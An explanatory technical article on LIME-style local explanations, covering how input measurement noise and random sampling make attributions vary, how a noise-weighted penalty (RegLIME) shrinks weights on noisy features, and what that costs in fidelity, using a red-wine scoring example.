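# Regularising LIME-style explanations against input noise, and what it costs in fidelity

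## What a LIME-style explanation is and how input noise reaches it

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, explains a machine-learning model's output for one input at a time. The model being explained, called the predictor, may be too large for anyone to read, such as a neural network or a forest of a thousand decision trees. LIME runs the predictor on many altered versions of the input and fits a much simpler model, called the surrogate, to the outputs, so it needs no access to the predictor's internals. The surrogate is usually linear, and its coefficients serve as the explanation. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method with the example of a doctor who receives a prediction of flu and a short list of reasons: sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

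That example assumes the symptoms are known. But many inputs are measurements, and errors in them carry over into the explanation. One remedy is to regularise the surrogate by adding a term to its fit that penalises large coefficients on badly measured features. The explanation then changes less when the readings change, but it may also describe the predictor less accurately. The practical question is how much accuracy is worth giving up for this stability.

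LIME is ten years old and still widely used. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, counted 21,343 papers citing the original by January 2025, with applications in healthcare, finance and manufacturing. In anaesthesiology it has lost ground to SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features using a rule from cooperative game theory. A 2026 review, *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, suggests that LIME's instability is part of the reason and that it is still useful for quick exploratory work. Recent studies apply LIME to data subject to measurement error. Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026), in *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework*, used it to explain fault alarms computed from three current and three voltage readings on a power system. Alalawi (2026), in *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*,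 used it on blood-test results from 615 people.

### The procedure on a table of data

In *Show or Suppress?*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021) trained a three-layer neural network on a public dataset of 1,599 red wines to predict a quality score from five chemical properties: alcohol, pH, sulphates, total sulphur dioxide and volatile acidity, which they label "vinegar taint". Suppose an inspector wants to know why one wine got its score.

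LIME first draws neighbours, which are artificial wines that differ from the real one. The standard LIME package draws 5,000 by default, and *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*, a 2026 clinical study, used the same number. In the basic scheme, LIME draws each numerical feature from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of that column in the training data. The draws centre on the average wine unless the user switches on an option to centre them on the wine being explained. The software also draws each column separately, ignoring correlations, so some artificial wines have combinations of values that no real wine would have.

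The predictor then scores every neighbour. Nobody has to taste anything at this stage, because the predictor's own output is the thing to imitate.

Next, each neighbour receives a closeness weight, which falls off with its distance from the explained wine. In the form that Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, give for the standard software, this is

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / 2ν²)

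where x is the explained input, z a neighbour, D the distance between them and ν the kernel width, which sets how fast the weight falls. The default ν is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. That is a generous width. For a wine at the average of the data, with features in standard-deviation units, a typical neighbour still keeps a closeness weight of about 0.41, however many columns there are. "Local" is a loose word here. Christoph Molnar, in the chapter *LIME* of the handbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, calls the choice of neighbourhood the method's biggest problem and shows a case where a different kernel width reverses the explanation.

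Finally LIME fits the surrogate g(z) = b + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d by choosing the intercept b and the weights w₁ to w_d that minimise

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + α‖w‖²

The sum runs over all neighbours z. f(z) is the predictor's output, g(z) is the surrogate's, and π(z) makes errors on close neighbours count more than errors on distant ones. In the second term, w is the list of all d weights, ‖w‖² is the sum of their squares, and α is a constant the user sets.

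The second term is ordinary ridge regularisation, which pulls every weight towards zero by an amount that depends on the size of the first term. With a single feature in standard-deviation units and closeness weights near 1, the ridge solution is the unpenalised weight multiplied by n/(n + α), where n is the number of neighbours. At n = 5,000, the default α = 1 removes about 0.02% of the weight, and removing a sixth of it takes α = 1,000. When Garreau and von Luxburg ran the software 100 times on a linear predictor, the result at α = 1 matched a fit with no penalty, and shrinkage appeared only once α approached the number of neighbours. The default penalty therefore has almost no effect on the standard package's results unless the kernel is very narrow, in which case most closeness weights are tiny and even a small α matters. The ridge term also applies the same α to the weights on alcohol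 and pH, however noisy either reading is.

How good is the resulting surrogate? Fidelity is how closely its outputs match the predictor's over a stated set of inputs. The usual set is the neighbourhood itself, and the usual measure is a weighted R²,

1 − Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² / Σ π(z)(f(z) − f̄)²

where f̄ is the predictor's average output over the neighbours. A value of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no improvement on a constant. Nanduri and colleagues report that linear surrogates tracked their fault detector well and did poorly on a second predictor, of energy use in buildings, whose output depends on building type in a strongly non-linear way. Fidelity is one way to measure faithfulness, the wider property that an explanation reflects what the predictor does.

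A LIME surrogate can lose fidelity even without a regularisation penalty. In *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg proved for a simplified version of tabular LIME with a linear predictor that the surrogate's local error generally stays above zero. Any fidelity lost to regularisation is in addition to this error.

Stability, a separate property, is how little an explanation changes when its input changes slightly. Some writers, including Nanduri and colleagues, also use the word for agreement between repeated runs on the same input. Those runs differ because the neighbours are random. Gruber's *LIME and Sampling* gives an example in which two seeds produce quite different surrogates. It is better to treat this variation separately and call it sampling variance.

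### Weights and attributions

A feature's weight is how much the surrogate's score changes when that feature increases by one unit. If the weight on alcohol is 2.5, the score rises by 2.5 points for each extra percentage point of alcohol. A feature's attribution is its weight times its value, w_j·x_j for feature j, which is what the feature contributes to this particular wine's score. The attributions and the intercept add up to the surrogate's output. Wang and colleagues show users the attributions as bars, which extend right for positive contributions and left for negative ones.

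A feature with a large weight can still have a small attribution if its value is near zero, and where zero lies depends on the scale. If alcohol content is measured as the difference from the average wine, a wine with average alcohol content has an alcohol attribution of zero, whatever the weight.

For text and images, weight and attribution are the same number, because each feature is either present or absent and has the value 1 in the original input. The features are words or patches of similar pixels, and LIME alters the input by removing words or turning patches grey. Molnar's chapter *LIME* gives the example of a YouTube comment, "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)", which a decision tree rates as spam with probability 0.99. In the altered versions that lack "channel!", the probability drops to 0.17 whichever other words remain, and that word gets the only non-zero weight. A standard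 deviation of measurement error has no obvious meaning for a word that is either present or absent.

The standard software also uses present-or-absent features for tabular data. By default, it divides each continuous feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data, and the surrogate uses features such as "alcohol lies in this bin". Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, sampling variance aside, every input in the same set of bins gets the same explanation. A small error in a reading therefore has no effect on the explanation unless it moves the reading into another bin, in which case the explanation can change abruptly.

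In their formula for a linear predictor, a feature's coefficient equals the predictor's slope times the gap between the sampling mean of the occupied bin and the average of the other bins' means. With a slope of 3 points per percentage point of alcohol and bin means of 9, 10, 11 and 12 per cent (made-up figures), the coefficient is 3 × (10 − 10.67), or −2, in the second bin and 3 × (11 − 10.33), or +2, in the third. Two wines with nearly the same alcohol content, on either side of the edge between these bins, therefore get coefficients of opposite sign, even though the predictor's slope never changes. Both coefficients are calculated correctly, since each compares one bin with the rest, but that is unlikely to reassure an inspector who reads "alcohol lowers the score" for one bottle and "alcohol raises it" for a nearly identical one.

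Wang and colleagues use the other form, in which the surrogate acts on the feature values themselves. This is the natural choice for work on input noise, because an error in percentage points of alcohol, for example, can only be related to a weight per percentage point.

### An uncertain alcohol reading

Input noise is random error in a measured feature value, and σ is its standard deviation for that feature. For one wine that Wang and colleagues present, the alcohol reading has an uncertainty of ±1.0 percentage points. The ± gives the half-width of a 90% interval, so σ is about 0.6 percentage points if the errors are normally distributed. The attribution to alcohol for this wine is +2.5.

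Suppose this +2.5 comes from a weight of 2.5 and a reading one percentage point above the average wine. If the true alcohol content is one point lower than the reading, the wine has average alcohol content and the attribution should be zero. If it is one point higher, the attribution should be +5. The bar on the inspector's screen could therefore represent any contribution from zero to twice the one shown.

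Three things have shifted along the way. The recorded value is off by some error ε. The predictor receives the recorded value, so its output is off as well, and that can matter for the decision. Wang and colleagues asked participants to accept wines that they judged to score above 50 out of 100, and they deliberately picked borderline bottles. In 29 of the 30 cases the confidence interval around the predicted score reached both sides of the average score, which was also the line between accepting and rejecting. Last comes the explanation, whose neighbourhood LIME builds around the recorded wine and not the true one. If the true value is x with weight w, and the error changes the fitted weight by Δw, the attribution to alcohol changes by

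w·ε + Δw·(x + ε)

The first part is the old weight applied to the error. It is present even when the predictor is exactly linear and the surrogate matches it perfectly. The second part arises when the predictor is curved, so that a surrogate fitted at a slightly different point has a different slope. In the wine data, for example, more alcohol generally goes with a higher score, but above 14% it goes with a lower one. If the instrument records a 13.5% wine as 14.5%, the surrogate is fitted where the score falls with alcohol instead of where it rises.

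Some of this movement reflects the predictor rather than a defect in LIME, because the predictor's score does change when the alcohol reading changes. Suppressing that movement would make the surrogate more stable but less faithful to the predictor.

Wang and colleagues consider three responses. The first is to show the uncertainty by drawing many noisy versions of the reading, computing the attribution for each, and displaying the spread beside the bar. This doesn't change the surrogate, and it leaves the reader to deal with the uncertainty.

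The second is to suppress the uncertainty within the surrogate. For this they introduced a noise penalty, λ‖σ∘w‖², which replaces the ridge term and penalises each weight according to the noise in its feature. In the wine example, the attribution to alcohol fell from +2.5 to +1.3, and that to vinegar taint, the other uncertain feature, shrank from −1.2 to −0.5. The attributions to the three well-measured features rose to compensate, with sulphur dioxide going from +0.9 to +1.4, sulphates from +0.5 to +0.7, and pH from −0.4 to −0.3. The sum of the five attributions changed little, from 2.3 to 2.6, but its distribution across the features is quite different.

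The third response is to retrain the predictor with a penalty on its reliance on noisy features. The explanation then describes a model that actually depends less on the alcohol reading. Retraining also changes the predictions, and it requires access to the training process, which the people who need the explanation often lack.

Suppression is much the easier of the two to apply because it requires only the ability to query the predictor. But it does not change the neural network that scored the wine, which responds to alcohol and sulphur dioxide exactly as it did before. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the regularised surrogate can diverge from the predictor it describes.

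## Measuring how much an explanation varies, and why

A penalty on the surrogate reduces its fidelity, so the user should know how much variation the penalty could remove before adding it. The wine's alcohol attribution can change for three reasons: the reading contains an error, LIME fits a different weight when the reading changes, and LIME samples the neighbours at random. The noise penalty acts directly on only the first.

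### Fixed weights and refitted weights

With the surrogate held fixed, an error ε in a feature changes that feature's attribution by w·ε, so the attribution's variance is w²σ². For the wine, with a weight of 2.5 and a σ of 0.6 percentage points, the variance is 2.25 and the standard deviation is 1.5 points of score. If the errors in different features are independent, the variance of the surrogate's output is the sum of w_j²σ_j² over the features. This sum equals ‖σ∘w‖², the term that the noise penalty multiplies by λ.

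When LIME refits the surrogate, the weight changes too. Write w′ for the change in the weight per unit change in the reading x. For small errors, the attribution's variance is then about

(w + x·w′)²σ²

Suppose the reading is one point above average and the weight falls by 1 for each extra point of alcohol, because the predicted score levels off in strong wines. The variance is then (2.5 − 1)² × 0.36 = 0.81, about a third of the fixed-weight figure. If the weight rises by 1 instead, the variance is 4.41, about twice the fixed-weight figure. The fixed-weight formula can therefore give a variance that is much too high or too low unless the predictor is close to linear.

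The size of w′ also depends on where the draws are centred. By default, only the closeness weights depend on the reading. With five columns and the default kernel width, the weighted centre of the neighbourhood then moves by about a quarter of the error in the reading. If the user centres the draws on the explained wine, the weighted centre moves by the full error.

Penalising differences between explanations of nearby inputs directly limits how much the weights change. The noise penalty helps only indirectly, since smaller weights usually change less. A user who reports weights instead of attributions sees only the variation caused by changing weights, because a fixed weight has no variance.

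### Separating input noise from random neighbours

Two LIME runs on the same reading can also give different explanations. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) ran LIME 100 times on single data points and recorded how often each feature ranked in the top three. On data generated from a decision tree, the selected features changed from run to run. They also named LIME's settings and differences between data points as sources of uncertainty, but not measurement error.

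The law of total variance, a standard identity in probability, separates the random neighbours from the input noise:

Var(a) = Var(E[a | x̃]) + E[Var(a | x̃)]

Here a is the attribution from a single run and x̃ is a noisy copy of the input. The first term is the variance across copies of the attribution averaged over many seeds on each copy. This variance comes from input noise, and its square root is the attribution uncertainty. The second term is the sampling variance, which is the variance across seeds on one copy, averaged over the copies.

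Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use the same identity with randomly drawn versions of the predictor in place of noisy copies of the input. They run LIME once per version, which, as they point out, gives the total but not the split. To get the split, the user needs at least two seeds per copy:

1. Draw M noisy copies of the input, adding to each feature a random error with that feature's σ.
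2. Run LIME R times on each copy, with a new seed every time.
3. For each copy, compute the variance of the attribution across its R runs. The average over copies estimates the sampling variance.
4. Compute the variance of the M copy averages, and subtract the sampling variance divided by R, because an average of R runs still contains that much sampling error. The result estimates the variance due to input noise.

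Here is a made-up example with three copies of the wine and two runs on each. Alcohol is in percentage points above the average wine.

| Alcohol | Weights in the two runs | Attributions | Average attribution | Variance across runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.9, 3.3 | 1.16, 1.32 | 1.24 | 0.013 |
| 1.0 | 2.3, 2.7 | 2.30, 2.70 | 2.50 | 0.080 |
| 1.6 | 1.7, 2.1 | 2.72, 3.36 | 3.04 | 0.205 |

The sampling variance is the average of the last column, 0.10. The three average attributions have a variance of 0.85, and subtracting half of 0.10 leaves 0.80 for input noise. This is close to the 0.81 from the formula above, since the weights here fall by 1 per point of alcohol. A single run has a total variance of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.95. Even with unlimited neighbours, the standard deviation would only fall to 0.90.

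Three copies are far too few for real use. The relative standard error of a variance estimated from M normal values is about √(2/(M − 1)), which is 26% for 30 copies and 10% for 200. Two runs of 5,000 neighbours on each of 200 copies require two million calls to the predictor. That is easy with a small network but may be impractical with a slow simulation or a paid service.

Every copy needs new seeds. If all copies share the same seeds, much of their sampling error is the same and cancels in the comparison, so the subtraction in step 4 removes too much.

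Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, shows why a study needs to measure how much explanations vary between runs on unchanged data. Patel explained a random forest's income predictions for 120 people, then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age bin and explained the predictions again, using six versions of the binning. LIME's age weight changed in all six, but the typical change was larger than the change between two runs on the original data in only two. For KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that also relies on sampling, the change exceeded run-to-run variation in all six. Patel used the same seeds before and after binning, so LIME's four negative results mean that the effect was no larger than its run-to-run variation, not that there was no effect. Binning is a systematic change rather than random error, but with three bins it moved ages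 by 6.4 years on average. A user comparing two single runs of LIME could easily have mistaken sampling variance for an effect of the data, or the reverse.

### Monte Carlo propagation and the first-order formula

Drawing noisy inputs, explaining each one and computing the spread is known as Monte Carlo propagation. A cheaper method uses derivatives. Let J be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the change in attribution i per unit change in feature j, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the input noise. If the errors are independent, Σ has the values σ_j² on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For errors small enough that the attributions respond in a straight line, the covariance matrix of the attributions is

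JΣJᵀ

With fixed weights, J has the weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the diagonal of JΣJᵀ contains the terms w_j²σ_j². When the weights are refitted, each diagonal entry of J becomes w_i + x_i·∂w_i/∂x_i, and the other entries become x_i·∂w_i/∂x_j. An error in the alcohol reading can then change the attribution for vinegar taint, even if the vinegar reading is perfect.

To estimate J, the user explains the input once, then once more for each feature with that feature changed by a small step, and divides each difference by the step. Five features take six explanations, and the same J then works for any σ. With LIME, this division also magnifies the sampling error. In the example above, the weight has a standard deviation of about 0.28 between seeds. With a step of 0.01 and independent seeds, the estimated derivative of the attribution would be off by about 40, when the true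 value is 1.5. To reduce this error, the user can use the same seed for both runs, which cancels most of it, or take a step about as large as σ. The formula also fails for LIME's default binned features, because the derivative is zero everywhere except at a bin edge, so even a reading just short of an edge gets no uncertainty.

Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025) compared the two methods in *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and another to predict the fuel consumption of cars from nine features, and applied five explanation methods to each. Saliency, GradientInput, GuidedBackprop and Integrated Gradients use the network's gradients, while Occlusion covers parts of the input and records how the output changes. For ten random inputs from each dataset, they added normally distributed noise with σ ranging from 0.000001 to 0.5, and divided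 the total variance of the explanation by its squared size and by its number of entries.

The two estimates agreed for Occlusion on both datasets, and for GradientInput and Integrated Gradients on the car data. For Saliency and GuidedBackprop on the car data, both estimates were zero at low noise, probably because the network is piecewise linear, so a small change in the input does not change its gradient. On the digits, the first-order estimate failed for all four gradient methods. It kept shrinking towards zero as σ fell, while the Monte Carlo variance stopped falling below a certain σ. This plateau disappeared when Chiaburu and colleagues removed the network's ReLU activations, which make it piecewise linear. When they added noise to the parameters of the networks' final layers instead of the inputs, the two estimates always agreed.

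LIME was not among the five methods, but Chiaburu and colleagues say that LIME and KernelSHAP show similar plateaus because of their random sampling. This follows from the law of total variance, since the input-noise term goes to zero as σ shrinks but the sampling variance stays. They describe the remaining variance as irreducible, which is true only for a fixed number of neighbours. In the wine example, the input-noise variance is about 2.25σ², which is less than the sampling variance of 0.10 when σ is under about 0.2 percentage points. An inspector with an instrument that precise would gain more from extra neighbours than from any noise penalty.

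### Reducing sampling variance without a noise penalty

The simplest remedy is to draw more neighbours. For a version of LIME with continuous features, *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the number of neighbours sufficient to keep the error in the weights within ε grows as 1/ε², so halving ε quadruples that number. For present-or-absent features, *GLIME* (2023) gives a sufficient number that grows exponentially with the number of features, though far fewer are enough in practice. *S-LIME* (2021) adds neighbours until a hypothesis test indicates that the explanation is stable.

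Averaging repeated runs has much the same effect. The average of ten runs has a tenth of the sampling variance of one run, but needs ten times as many predictor calls. Repeating runs has the advantage of showing the user how much the explanations vary.

*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) introduced BayesLIME, which estimates that spread from a single run. It gives the weights a prior distribution centred on zero and treats the gap between predictor and surrogate as random error, larger for distant neighbours. The result is a probability distribution for the weights. Its mean is the ordinary LIME solution for the same neighbours, and its width gives a credible interval for each weight. To check the intervals, Slack and colleagues computed them from 100 neighbours and counted how often they contained the weight from a run with 10,000. Across 13 tests on tabular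 data and images, the 95% intervals contained it between 91.4% and 97.2% of the time.

The same machinery estimates how many more neighbours a run needs. For present-or-absent features, the number is

G = 4s² / (π̄ · (W/q)²) − S

where S is the number of neighbours drawn so far, s² the surrogate's average weighted squared error on them, π̄ their average closeness weight, W the permitted margin on either side of the estimate, and q the normal quantile, 1.96 for a 95% interval. With made-up values of S = 200, s² = 0.05, π̄ = 0.5 and W = 0.05, G is about 415. Cutting W to 0.025 raises it to about 2,260. Inputs differ a great deal in this respect. For images of the digit 4, the estimates ran from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest setting and up to 20,000 at stricter ones, so a single default for every input will waste calls on some and leave others unstable.

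These intervals cover only sampling variance. As the number of neighbours grows, they shrink towards zero, even if the alcohol reading is off by a whole percentage point. A narrow BayesLIME interval on an uncertain reading could easily mislead the inspector.

Choosing neighbours instead of drawing them at random further reduces the number of predictor calls needed. Slack and colleagues favour candidates for which the surrogate's prediction is most uncertain. On photographs of French bulldogs, the explanations settled within a couple of hundred calls, against more than 1,000 with random draws. They also measured how much explanations changed between nearby inputs, and found BayesLIME and its SHAP counterpart 53% more stable on average than the originals. Since BayesLIME gives the same estimate as LIME for the same neighbours, its gain in stability must come from how it chooses them.

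Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, refine the choice with a method they name EAGLE. It selects the candidates z with the largest value of

π(z) · zᵀVz

where V is the current covariance matrix of the weights, up to a constant factor. The product zᵀVz is large for a neighbour that would help settle the most uncertain weights, and π(z) keeps the choice close to the explained input. BayesLIME's rule leaves out π(z). On six datasets with 500 predictor calls per explanation, the overlap between the top five features of repeated runs was 0.65 to 0.77 for LIME and 0.78 to 0.86 for EAGLE, where 1 means identical lists. EAGLE needed 22% to 38% fewer calls than BayesLIME to shrink the uncertainty in the weights by the same amount, and 52% to 88% fewer to match it on a score for consistent signs and rankings.

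Careful selection saves predictor calls, but not necessarily time. On a dataset of criminal records, an explanation with 500 calls took LIME 0.11 seconds, EAGLE 8.2 and BayesLIME 14.6. In the time EAGLE needs for one explanation, LIME could do 72 runs and average them, which would cut the sampling standard deviation by a factor of more than eight. Careful selection makes sense when each call is slow or expensive, but for a small wine-scoring network, averaging many LIME runs is the better choice.

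### What the stability scores measure

Published stability scores differ in what changes between the explanations they compare. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) defines two scores that compare repeated runs on the same input, so both measure only sampling variance. The variables stability index takes every pair of runs, counts the features that both selected, divides by the number of features each run may select, and averages the results. The coefficients stability index puts a 95% confidence interval around each weight in each run and measures how often the intervals from two runs overlap. Both range from 0 to 100. In ten runs on a credit-scoring model, the scores were high with well-chosen settings and low with a poor kernel width and ridge penalty.

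A low coefficients index is a real warning, but a high one does not show that the weights barely move. If the intervals are accurate and equally wide, those from two runs will overlap about 99.4% of the time, however wide they are. A run with few neighbours, which has wide intervals, can therefore score as well as a run with many. Visani and colleagues themselves caution that a stable explanation may still fit the predictor poorly, so *OptiLIME* (2020) reports the two indices together with R².

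Other scores are computed by changing the input. The local Lipschitz score, which Slack and colleagues used for their 53% figure, is the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input, over a small region around the input. Lower scores are better. Because the score is a worst case and involves dividing by a small distance, a little sampling variance can inflate it badly.

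The credibility index that Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, propose takes an average instead. They explain 20 noisy copies of the input, with noise of 3% of each reading, and compute

max(0, 1 − D/N)

D is the weighted average of the absolute changes in the attributions, and N is the weighted average of the absolute attributions in the original explanation. In both, the second-ranked feature has half the weight of the first, the third has a third, and so on. A score of 1 means that nothing changed. The wine's two uncertain features have attributions of +2.5 and −1.2. If only these two are counted and they change by 1.2 and 0.3 on average, the weights are two thirds and one third, so D is 0.9, N is 2.07 and the score is 0.56.

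With LIME, this index mixes input noise with sampling variance, unless the user fixes the seed. For a random forest that predicts which telephone customers will leave, Văduva and colleagues report 0.95 with SHAP and 0.83 with LIME. For another model, which predicts staff departures, the scores were 0.94 and 0.52. They computed the SHAP values exactly, with no sampling, so some of the gap is probably LIME's sampling variance. Sampling variance can be measured by computing the index with no noise and a different seed for each run, because any shortfall from 1 is then due to sampling. On a scale where the average is zero, the 3% rule adds almost no noise to readings near the average, although the instrument is no more accurate there, so a known σ for each feature is better.

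| Measure | What differs between runs | Variation it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Variables stability index | Seed | Sampling variance, in which features appear |
| Coefficients stability index | Seed | Sampling variance, relative to its estimated size |
| Top-five overlap | Seed | Sampling variance, in the leading features |
| BayesLIME interval | Nothing; it needs one run | Sampling variance, in each weight |
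| Local Lipschitz score | Input, and seed unless fixed | Both sources together, at their worst |
| Credibility index | Input, and seed unless fixed | Both sources together, on average |
| Several seeds on each noisy copy | Input and seed, separately | Each source on its own |

The last two scores that change the input also respond differently when a penalty shrinks the weights. If a penalty halves every weight on every copy, the variance of each attribution falls by three quarters and the local Lipschitz score halves, but the features keep their order and relative sizes. The credibility index doesn't change, because D and N both halve. A penalty that improves only the absolute measures may therefore have done nothing except shrink the weights.

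## Penalising weights on noisy features

With the noise penalty in place of the ridge term, Wang and colleagues choose the surrogate's intercept and weights to minimise

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + λ‖σ∘w‖²

The loss of RegLIME, the regularised version of LIME, includes the penalty λ‖σ∘w‖², where ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so ‖σ∘w‖² = σ₁²w₁² + … + σ_d²w_d². If every feature has the same σ, the penalty becomes λσ²‖w‖², which is the original ridge term with α = λσ². RegLIME therefore differs from ridge-regularised LIME only when some features are noisier than others.

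### Solving for the weights

The loss is quadratic in the weights, so setting its derivatives to zero gives linear equations with an exact solution. First subtract from every feature its closeness-weighted average over the neighbours, and do the same with the predictor's outputs, which takes care of the intercept. Let Z be the resulting table, with one row per neighbour and one column per feature, and y the list of outputs. Let Π be the diagonal matrix of closeness weights and S the diagonal matrix with entries σ_j². Then

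w = (ZᵀΠZ + λS)⁻¹ ZᵀΠy

When λ = 0, this is the ordinary weighted least-squares fit. The intercept is the value that makes the surrogate's average output over the neighbours equal to the predictor's.

The formula is easier to read after dividing through by P, the sum of all the closeness weights, because ZᵀΠZ/P is the covariance matrix of the neighbours' features. When those features are uncorrelated, the equations separate and each weight is

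w_j = w_j⁰ · v_j / (v_j + (λ/P)σ_j²)

where w_j⁰ is the weight without a penalty and v_j is the variance of feature j among the neighbours.

Suppose we explain the predictor f = 3x₁ + x₂ at the point (1, 1). The neighbours are centred on that point, their two features are independent with variance 1, and the closeness weights add up to 1. The first feature has noise σ = 1, the second has none, and λ = 1. The penalty reduces the first weight from 3 to 3 × 1/(1 + 1) = 1.5 and leaves the second at 1, whereas ridge with α = 1 would halve both.

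The effect of a given λ depends on P, the sum of the closeness weights. For an average wine with five continuous features, the mean closeness weight in the standard package is about 0.47, so 5,000 neighbours give a P of about 2,300. With λ = 1 and this P, the first weight in the example would be 2.999. Anyone who copies a value of λ from another study needs to know whether that study's software scaled the closeness weights to add up to 1.

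The kernel width also matters because a narrower kernel reduces v_j. If the neighbours in the example had a variance of 0.25 instead of 1, the first weight would fall to 0.6. For the same instrument and λ/P, a more local explanation therefore shrinks the noisy feature's weight more.

A feature with σ = 0 has no penalty, so if two such features duplicate each other, the equations have no unique solution. Keeping a very small ridge term alongside the noise penalty solves this.

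### What the penalty measures

If the input changes by an error ε, the output of a fixed linear surrogate changes by wᵀε, which is short for w₁ε₁ + … + w_dε_d. The variance of that change is

Var(wᵀε) = wᵀΣw

where Σ is again the covariance matrix of the errors. For independent errors Σ equals S, and this is the penalty term ‖σ∘w‖².

Wang and colleagues want the surrogate's output at a noisy copy of the input to stay close to the predictor's output at the input itself, or g(x + ε) ≈ f(x). Averaged over the noise, the squared gap between the two is

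(f(x) − g(x))² + wᵀΣw

so a surrogate can miss the target through poor fit or through large weights on noisy features. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues write the noise part as wᵀw·σᵀσ, the product of two separate sums. For independent errors this is generally too large. With weights of (3, 1) and σ = (1, 0) it gives 10, while the true variance is 9. Minimising it would amount to ridge regression, which also shrinks the weight on the exact feature. The loss function itself contains the right term.

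When errors are correlated, for example because one badly calibrated instrument takes both readings, the solution needs the full matrix Σ in place of S. This can change the sign of a weight. Suppose that both features in the example have σ = 1. With independent errors, the weights become (1.5, 0.5). With a correlation of 0.9 between the errors, the full penalty gives about (1.60, −0.22). The surrogate's output then falls as x₂ rises, although the predictor's output rises, because a negative weight on x₂ cancels part of the error that x₂ shares with x₁.

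These weights reduce the variance of the surrogate's output under the correlated errors to 1.97, compared with 3.85 for (1.5, 0.5). But they are hard to defend as an explanation, because they give the wrong sign for a feature whose effect on the predictor is simple. The diagonal penalty may be better for a user who plans to show the weights to people, even though it underestimates the noise here.

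The penalty also leaves the relative uncertainty of an attribution unchanged. With fixed weights, the attribution w·x has a standard deviation of |w|σ, so the standard deviation relative to the size of the attribution is σ/|x|, whatever the weight. For an alcohol reading one point above average with a σ of 0.6 points, that ratio is 60% before and after suppression. RegLIME shortens the alcohol bar and its error bar in the same proportion, so if alcohol's contribution could plausibly have been negative before, it still could be. The noisy feature does, however, contribute less to the variation of the surrogate's output and take up less of the explanation.

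### Adding noise to the inputs gives the same surrogate

The user can get the same weights without a penalty by adding noise to the neighbours. Run the predictor on each neighbour z and keep its output. Then add a random error ε to the neighbour's features, and fit the surrogate to predict the stored output from the noisy features. At one neighbour, the average squared error over the noise is

E[(f(z) − g(z + ε))²] = E[(f(z) − g(z) − wᵀε)²] = (f(z) − g(z))² + wᵀΣw

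The cross term vanishes because the errors average zero. Multiplying by the closeness weights and adding up over the neighbours gives

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + P · wᵀΣw

If the errors are independent, this is the RegLIME loss with λ = P. Any other λ corresponds to multiplying the noise variance by λ/P. When P = 2,300, setting λ = 1 is like adding errors with about a fiftieth of the instrument's standard deviation.

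The idea comes from neural network training. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) showed that adding a little noise to a network's inputs has the same effect as penalising the squared slopes of its output. Tikhonov regularisation is the general name for quadratic penalties like this one, and ridge is the simplest. Bishop expanded the network's output in powers of the noise, up to second order. Besides the squared slopes, the noise adds a term containing the network's curvature times the gap between its output and the target. This term can be negative, which makes it awkward to minimise directly, but Bishop showed that to this order it vanishes at the minimum.

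Bishop assumes small noise and a network flexible enough to match the average target at every input. A linear surrogate lacks that flexibility, but its curvature and the higher-order terms are zero, so the equivalence is exact for noise of any size. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) makes the same point for linear regression with equal noise in every feature, where the penalty is plain ridge.

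The targets must be the predictor's outputs on the clean neighbours. If the user runs the predictor on the noisy neighbours, its outputs change with the noise and there is no penalty. In the example, the surrogate would recover the weights (3, 1) exactly, because every noisy neighbour still satisfies f = 3x₁ + x₂. The noise would only widen the neighbourhood slightly. This mistake is easy to make in code, because calling the predictor after adding the noise looks as reasonable as calling it before.

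For a linear surrogate, the penalty formula is the better choice because injecting noise adds sampling variance. Injection is more useful with other surrogates. A small decision tree, for example, has no weights to penalise, but the user can still fit it to noisy features and clean targets without extra calls to the predictor. With a curved surrogate, such as a quadratic, injection and a penalty on slopes can give different results because the curvature term may not be zero.

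### The same shrinkage as a statistical problem

Statisticians have long known this shrinkage as a fault. When they regress an outcome on a feature measured with error, the estimated slope comes out too close to zero, an effect called attenuation. Regression that allows for such errors goes by the name of errors-in-variables regression. As Jerzak and Jessee (2025), in *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors*, set out, the slope on a single noisy feature is the true slope multiplied by

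variance of the feature / (variance of the feature + variance of the error)

This is the RegLIME factor for uncorrelated neighbours with λ = P. In the example it is 1/(1 + 1), which again turns 3 into 1.5.

With several features, the variance in this formula becomes the residual variance, the part of the noisy feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. The factor is smaller when the features are correlated, because the others then carry some of the same information as the noisy one. According to *MEBoost* (2017), error in a single feature can bias the coefficients of all the others, even those without error, and can reverse signs.

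Jerzak and Jessee study political traits such as ideology, which have no natural scale, so researchers rescale their noisy estimates to a variance of 1. This makes the attenuation milder, with a factor of 1/√(1 + σ²) for a trait of variance 1. The same happens if a LIME user injects noise and then lets the software standardise the noisy columns. The first weight in the example is then 3/√2, or about 2.12, instead of 1.5. Standardising before adding the noise avoids this.

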